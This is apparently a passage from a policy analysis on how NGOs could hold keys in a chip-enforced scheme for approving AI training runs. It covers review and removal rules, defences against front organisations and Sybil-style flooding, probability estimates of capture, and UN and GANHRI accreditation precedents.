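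A two-year review cycle is shorter than the five-year cycle for national human rights institutions. A new director, a large grant or a change of government can alter an NGO's position in months, so reviewers should also be able to start a review early if one of these happens. Scheduling reviews much more often would take up too much of a small organisation's time and give anyone who controlled the reviewers a regular way to threaten it.

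Three months for removal is a compromise between four days, which is too short for an honest NGO to find its records and a lawyer, and Hungary's two and a half years, which is far too long to settle who holds a key. A substitute would fill the seat in the meantime. The panel should need more than a bare majority to remove a holder, perhaps four votes out of five, because otherwise a government that had captured three members could remove its critics one by one.

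Someone must still appoint the examiners and the panel, which brings governments back into the process. States will probably hold most of the other keys and would be unlikely to accept NGOs chosen without them. They could be given a limited say through a fixed number of rejections, like those lawyers in some countries have when choosing a jury. Suppose ten candidates pass every test for three seats, and each of four governments with a key may reject one without giving a reason. At least six candidates remain, and the key body could choose three of them by lot. A government would surely reject the critic it feared most, so the public would lose some of the best candidates. But each government could reject only one candidate per round, and it couldn't keep a seat empty for 15 years by asking questions.

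Several bodies with little in common could each appoint a minority of the examiners. These could be, for example, a group of supreme courts, a federation of national science academies and an association of public auditors. Each examiner would serve a single term, with the terms ending in different years. To control the examiners, a government would then have to win over at least two of these bodies and wait several years for enough places to fall vacant.

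## How would a full set of rules stand up to someone trying to game it?

A government that wants several keys can found some NGOs, pay others through a chain of foundations, and prosecute honest applicants at home. A rule that stops one of these tactics may not stop the others, and two sensible rules can interfere with each other.

The rules below are an illustration. Nobody has proposed this set, and the percentages are judgements.

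1. No government, AI company or other keyholder may appoint, dismiss or instruct the NGO's leaders. Nobody who works for a government, or did so in the past three years, may lead it.
2. No single government or AI company may supply more than 10 per cent of the NGO's income, and no other source may supply more than a third. Examiners trace the money to its source before they apply these limits.
3. The NGO publishes the names of its founders, its leaders' other jobs, and every funder that provides more than 5 per cent of its income.
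4. Before the key body admits an NGO, anyone has 30 days to object with evidence, and the NGO can reply.
5. An NGO does not automatically lose its seat when its own government sanctions it. A panel examines the reasons first.
6. No two NGO keyholders may have the same home state, meaning the country where most of their leaders live, or share a funder that rule 3 makes them name.

Applicants would also take a knowledge test, but a rich sponsor could hire people who would pass it.

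The examples use a 5-of-7 rule in which NGOs hold five of the seven seats. States and companies would probably never give up that many, but this split makes a good stress test. Three fronts, meaning NGOs that a government or company secretly controls, could block every request, and five could approve any request.

### Flooding the key body with applicants

Suppose 100 NGOs apply and 20 of them are fronts. The examiners stop 80 per cent of the fronts and wrongly reject 25 per cent of the independent groups. These figures are all assumptions. A check for serving officials caught close to 80 per cent of the Chinese NGOs that ICIJ identified as GONGOs, though those organisations weren't trying to pass it. Nobody has measured a comparable rate of wrongful rejection.

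The sponsor of the fronts then sends in 80 more.

| | First round | With 80 more fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent groups that apply | 80 | 80 |
| Fronts that apply | 20 | 100 |
| Independent groups that pass | 60 | 60 |
| Fronts that pass | 4 | 20 |
| **Fronts among those that pass** | **4 of 64, or 6%** | **20 of 80, or 25%** |

Both columns assume that examiners stop 80 per cent of the fronts. To keep the share at 6 per cent after the flood, they would have to stop 96 per cent.

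The real result could be worse, because the sponsor would learn from the first round. If it modelled all 80 new fronts on the four that passed, and the examiners missed the same thing each time, 84 of the 144 successful applicants would be fronts, or 58 per cent. The larger pool would also take longer to examine. If each applicant takes one examiner two weeks, a team of four needs 50 weeks for 100 applicants and 90 weeks for 180.

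Computer scientists call this kind of trick a Sybil attack, a term introduced in Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Computer networks often guard against a faulty machine by giving the same job to several machines. This fails if one machine can pose as several. Douceur proved that, under realistic conditions, an attacker can always do this unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different machine.

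The key body would be such an authority, but its job is harder. Two fronts are separate organisations, with different staff and registration numbers, so the examiners have to find out whether both take orders from one ministry. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) points out a similar limit in a system where verified people sign. Authentication proves who someone is but not why they are there, so an eligible infiltrator can still sign. The chips could not detect shared control either. Petrie and Aarne's sample code for counting approvals ignores a second signature from the same signer, but it would count two fronts with two keys as two approvals.

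Two of Douceur's proofs apply quite directly to NGOs. In the first, a network tests each identity by giving it a task that takes substantial resources, such as solving a hard puzzle. If the network tests identities one at a time, an attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzle for each in turn, so a single machine can pass as any number of identities. A government could likewise lend the same three AI experts to one front NGO for its knowledge test in March and to another in June. The key body should therefore test all applicants on the same day and compare their staff lists.

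The second proof shows that if a network accepts anyone whom, say, two members vouch for, two dishonest members can bring in as many false identities as they like. A key body that filled vacancies on the recommendation of two sitting keyholders would have the same weakness. Keyholders can nominate candidates, but every candidate should still go through the full examination.

Rule 6 is the best defence here against a flood of front organisations. If all 100 fronts are in one country, together they can win only one seat. To get three, the sponsor needs fronts in three countries, with leaders who live there and can keep a secret. A large state could still do this, but having 80 copies of the same organisation would no longer help it much.

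### From applicants to seats

Suppose there is no rule 6, and the key body fills its five NGO seats by lot from the applicants that passed. If *p* is the chance that any one seat goes to a front, the chance that three or more do is

P(3 or more) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

This is the binomial formula for five seats. The first term is the chance of exactly three fronts. It multiplies *p*³, for the three seats they win, by (1 − *p*)², for the two they don't, and by 10, the number of ways to choose three seats out of five. The other two terms give the chances of exactly four fronts and of five.

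Before the flood, *p* is 4/64, or 0.0625, and the formula gives a chance of about 0.2 per cent that fronts can block every request. After it, *p* is 0.25 and the chance is about 10 per cent. The share of fronts has risen fourfold, but the chance has risen almost fiftyfold because a block needs three fronts at once.

The formula is slightly wrong for a real draw, since an NGO cannot win more than one seat. Correcting for this gives 0.09 per cent before the flood and 9.7 per cent after it. Both versions assume that all the fronts work for the same sponsor. Fronts for three rival governments would not often refuse the same request.

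If the sponsor already holds one of the other two keys openly, it needs only two fronts to block a run, and flooding raises its chance of getting at least two from 3.4 per cent to 37 per cent. Five fronts would be enough to approve a run without anyone else's help, but the chance of getting them is only about 0.1 per cent even after flooding. Flooding is therefore mainly useful for blocking runs, which would help a state that wanted to slow everyone else's AI development much more than a leader who needed a dangerous run approved.

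### One donor behind several seats

Honest NGOs can cause the same problem if they depend on the same money. If each of the five holders has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to pressure on a given request, independently of the others, the formula above, with *p* = 0.1, gives a chance of about 0.9 per cent that three or more give in.

Now assume that three of the five NGOs depend on one donor, who has a 10 per cent chance of swaying all three together. The chance that three or more are swayed is then at least 10 per cent, roughly twelve times as high as before, even though no single NGO has become easier to sway.

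A limit on shared funders removes most of the extra risk. If the donor can support only two holders and sways them together, the figure falls to 2.8 per cent, because at least one of the other three must also give in. With a limit of one, the figure returns to 0.9 per cent. Rule 6 therefore allows a large funder only one seat, even though a limit of two would be easier for applicants to meet in a field with few donors.

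*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) discusses the same weakness in systems where several software agents must approve an action. It calls this "capturing the quorum" and warns that a group whose members are compromised together can approve something harmful while seeming to follow the procedure. Its remedies include requiring members to have different operators and be in different jurisdictions.

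But any limit per funder gives a funder a reason to pose as several. A similar problem has arisen in DAOs, online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Some voting systems try to limit large holders' power by counting the square root of each account's tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one account gets 100 votes. If they spread the tokens evenly over 100 accounts, each account gets ten votes, for a total of 1,000. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examines this weakness in 50 real DAO proposals and finds that an attacker can take control with a tiny fraction of the capital that honest voters hold.

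A donor could also split a gift and route it through several foundations, or through 2,000 people who give $50 each. Examiners could trace the money through the foundations, but they might miss the small donations unless they interviewed some of those people.

### Four invented applicants

| Applicant | Control (rule 1) | Funding (rule 2) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership group branded a foreign agent at home | Passes | Passes | Admit, if rule 6 allows |
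| Well-run institute led by a serving official | Fails | Passes | Reject |
| AI safety institute funded from AI company shares | Passes | Fails | Reject for now |
| New group with no record | Passes | Passes | Unclear |

**The membership group** has 30,000 members who elect its board and whose fees provide most of its income. Its largest outside funder is a foreign foundation that provides 8 per cent of its income. Its home government has called it a foreign agent and cancelled its registration. Rule 5 is easy to apply here. The panel finds that the government acted because the group criticised a minister, so it disregards the sanction.

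The other rules cause more trouble. Rule 3 requires the group to name the foundation. The group's government has banned the foundation, so publishing the name could send staff still in the country to prison. The key body could let the examiners see the name and keep it from the public. But then nobody outside could object to that funder under rule 4, and a front could ask for the same secrecy by claiming to be in danger. The key body should allow this secrecy only where the examiners can confirm both the funder and the threat.

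Most of the group's board has also moved to Berlin, which makes Germany its home state under rule 6. If another keyholder is already based there, the group cannot have a seat. This would happen often, because exiles tend to gather in a few cities. If the rules made an exception, the German government could put pressure on two keyholders. The group would do better to spread its board over several countries, if it can afford to.

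**The well-run institute** is 25 years old, publishes audited accounts, scores highest on the knowledge test and takes no government money. Its director also heads a department in the science ministry, so rule 1 excludes it. This may be unfair to her, since the ministry may never have given her an order about the institute's work. But the ministry could end her career after a vote it disliked, and no audit would reveal that threat.

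The institute can respond by promoting her deputy, who has never worked for a government. It then passes on paper, and could well be admitted unless the examiners or an objector can show that the ministry chose the deputy.

The same rule would reject people it is not meant for. German professors are usually civil servants, so an examiner who read the rule literally would bar an NGO led by one. The rule should instead cover people whom a minister or a ruling party can instruct. Examiners could not decide this from a job title, since professors can speak freely in one country and answer to a party committee in another.

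**The AI safety institute** understands training runs better than any other applicant. It gets 40 per cent of its income from a foundation that still holds the shares an AI company's founder endowed it with. This exceeds the limit, which is one third if independent trustees run the foundation and 10 per cent if the company's own people do.

Suppose the institute gives up the grant, and the company's seven founders each offer it 9 per cent of its income from their own money. Each founder is under both limits, but together they provide 63 per cent, and they all lose money if the company's share price falls. The key body should count gifts from a company's founders, directors and senior managers as gifts from the company. It would have to decide who counts as a senior manager, and some groups with many donors among ordinary engineers would be borderline cases.

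Rejecting this institute might leave no keyholder who can spot a flaw in the safety tests. The keyholders could still pay the institute for advice, and get a second opinion if they thought the advice favoured the company. If the institute later replaced most of the money, it could apply again.

**The new group** is eight months old. Six engineers from four countries founded it, and 9,000 people donated to it online. None of the six has worked for a government. The examiners find nothing wrong, but they would also find nothing wrong if an intelligence service had set up the group and chosen its founders carefully. An objection is unlikely, since nobody has worked with the group long enough to know of a problem.

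The rules do not settle this case. The key body could demand a record of, say, five years, which would make fronts more expensive but also exclude some honest newcomers. A government could still wait out the five years, or look for an older NGO that already has a record and take it over.

A trial would be better. The group could study old requests that are no longer sensitive and write down how it would have voted and why, before seeing what the keyholders decided. After two years the key body would have perhaps 20 of these opinions, from which it could judge whether the group understands the evidence. A front organization could still behave well until it had a key, so the group would need reviews after admission, like every other keyholder.

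### Taking over an NGO that already has a seat

Some NGOs have changed hands after the United Nations accredited them. *Indian Chronicles* (Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues, 2020), an investigation for the research group EU DisinfoLab, describes a network that had promoted Indian interests and attacked Pakistan since 2005. It traces at least ten UN-accredited NGOs to the network and links them to an Indian business, the Srivastava Group. All ten were once real organisations that had stopped operating. The network revived them and used their track records to get speaking time at the UN.

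One of these NGOs was the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, an American group that had been inactive since the late 1970s. Its former chairman, the lawyer Louis Sohn, seemingly attended a Human Rights Council meeting in 2007, although he had died in 2006. Another NGO had represented the canning industry until the organization closed in 2007. In its new form, it sent students in Geneva to the UN to talk about Pakistan. A former member of the European Parliament mentioned in EU DisinfoLab's report disputed parts of it. EU DisinfoLab corrected some details but stood by its findings.

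The investigators relied heavily on records of who had registered the websites, which showed that one email address had been used to register many of them. They note that people now often register sites anonymously, so the next network may be harder to find this way.

A keyholder would have to vote regularly, so nobody could take over the seat of a dormant NGO. A buyer could still get control of an NGO whose founder wants to retire or which has lost its main grant. The key body should require every holder to report certain changes within a month, including a new director, a new funder above 5 per cent or a move to another country. Each report would trigger a short check. A holder that failed to report a change could be removed, and an official could prove the failure from documents.

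Slow changes would get past these rules. If a government gets one of its own people appointed to an NGO's nine-member board each year, it has a majority after five years, and nothing unusual happens in any single year. A reviewer who only compared the board with its membership at the last review would see one or two new names. Reviewers should compare it with the board on the day the NGO was admitted, and ask who proposed each new member.

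Regular reviews also leave a long gap between someone taking control of an NGO and the NGO losing its key. If the key body reviews each holder every two years, an NGO taken over at a random moment has on average a year until its next review begins. If the review then takes two and a half months and removal takes three, the NGO keeps its key for about 17 and a half months. This falls to five and a half months if someone reports the change at once and the key body immediately starts a special review.

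Fixed terms limit the damage from a takeover nobody notices, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends rotating the members of such groups for this reason. But each round of admissions gives fronts another chance to get in. Under the flooded conditions above, fronts have a 10 per cent chance of winning at least three of the five seats when all five are filled at once. Over three such rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 28 per cent. Terms of six or eight years, with one seat falling vacant at a time, would be safer than replacing everyone every two years.

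### How a removal would reach the chips

A decision to remove an NGO has no effect until the chips stop accepting its key. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the list of authorised signers is part of the rules inside the chip, and an approved update can change who is listed or how many signatures a request needs. Removing a keyholder could therefore require the keyholders' signatures.

Under a 5-of-7 rule, three front organizations could then refuse to sign the update that would remove them. The four honest holders could not remove them without a fifth signature, even though removal would matter most in that situation.

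Petrie and Aarne also say that different kinds of update could need approval from different people. The removal panel could therefore control the list of signers, with four of its five members having to sign any change. This would solve the first problem but create a worse one, because anyone who captured four panel members could replace all seven keyholders and then approve whatever they liked.

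The chips could limit the panel's power by accepting only one replacement every six months, and only the substitute that the key body named when it filled the seat. Replacing five holders would then take at least two years, which would give other people time to notice and react. However, the panel also could not quickly remove three front organizations if it discovered them at the same time.

An operator could also delay the removal by not installing the update. The chip could then keep accepting the removed NGO's signature until its current rules expire, which might take three months.

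### Why removal should not be easy

These delays make a quick removal rule attractive, but a government that controls a front NGO and a government that hates an honest one would both use it.

In January 2026, Algeria persuaded the UN's NGO Committee to act against two organisations and accused four others of impersonation and "NGO hopping". According to ISHR, Algeria alleged that the same people had spoken for different NGOs at the Human Rights Council. The alleged conduct closely resembles what Machado and colleagues found in the Indian network, so the accusation could be a useful warning, but it could also be an easy way to harass NGOs that share a few volunteers. The Committee asked the four for documents, which was a reasonable first step.

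The grounds for removal matter as much as the speed. The United Nations' *ECOSOC Resolution 1996/31* (1996) allows removal when an NGO clearly abuses its status through a pattern of acts against the UN's principles, including "politically motivated acts" against member states. Any sharp criticism of a government could fit that description. The resolution also allows removal of an NGO that has made no positive or effective contribution to the UN's work in the past three years. OMCT, an anti-torture organisation, reports a European Union warning that states might withdraw an NGO's status as a reprisal.

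A rule that let the panel remove keyholders for "unreasonable" refusals would be open to the same abuse. A developer or government could call every refusal unreasonable, and an NGO that refused often would soon have to defend its seat. The panel should remove a keyholder only for things it can show without judging the keyholder's votes, such as taking a bribe, hiding a funder, failing a control test or leaking evidence.

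Even a good panel makes mistakes, so an accuser who keeps trying may eventually succeed. If the panel upholds 5 per cent of false accusations, each about something new, a government that makes one accusation a year against an honest NGO has a 19 per cent chance of removing it within a four-year term (1 − 0.95⁴). If the government makes one every three months, the chance is 56 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and the NGO would also spend much of the four years answering accusations. The key body could limit each accuser to one case a year against the same holder unless the accuser brings serious new evidence. It could also make the accuser pay the holder's costs if the panel finds the case baseless. A government could still recruit others to accuse on its behalf, which would be another form of Sybil attack.

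National human rights institutions get much more time. When the accreditation committee of their global alliance, GANHRI, recommends a downgrade, the institution has a year to fix the problems, according to GANHRI's *After the session*. In March 2025 the committee recommended downgrading India's commission because it doubted the commission's independence. The commission challenged the recommendation with the support of its counterparts in Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe, according to Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Bureau must uphold SCA's downgrade recommendation for the NHRCI* (2025). The challenge failed, but the matter went back to the committee. A year after the recommendation, rights groups were still calling for action in a joint appeal, Human Rights Watch's *GANHRI Members Should Sustain Pressure for Reforms at the Indian Human Rights* (2026).

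The alliance can move faster in an emergency. Soldiers seized power in Niger in July 2023, and that autumn the committee recommended the immediate suspension of Niger's commission (GANHRI, 2023). A key body could also suspend a holder at once if soldiers occupied the holder's office or someone stole its key. The substitute would then sign instead. The key body should define those emergencies in advance, or an accuser would call every case urgent.

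The committee's treatment of complaints is also worth copying. The Asia Pacific Forum's *SCA Practice Note 2* says that an effective institution can expect criticism from many sides, and that the committee considers this when weighing outsiders' reports. The committee gives the institution its reasons and a chance to respond before deciding whether to start a special review. A keyholder that refuses a powerful government's request will attract complaints too, so the panel should judge each complaint on its evidence and ignore how many there are.
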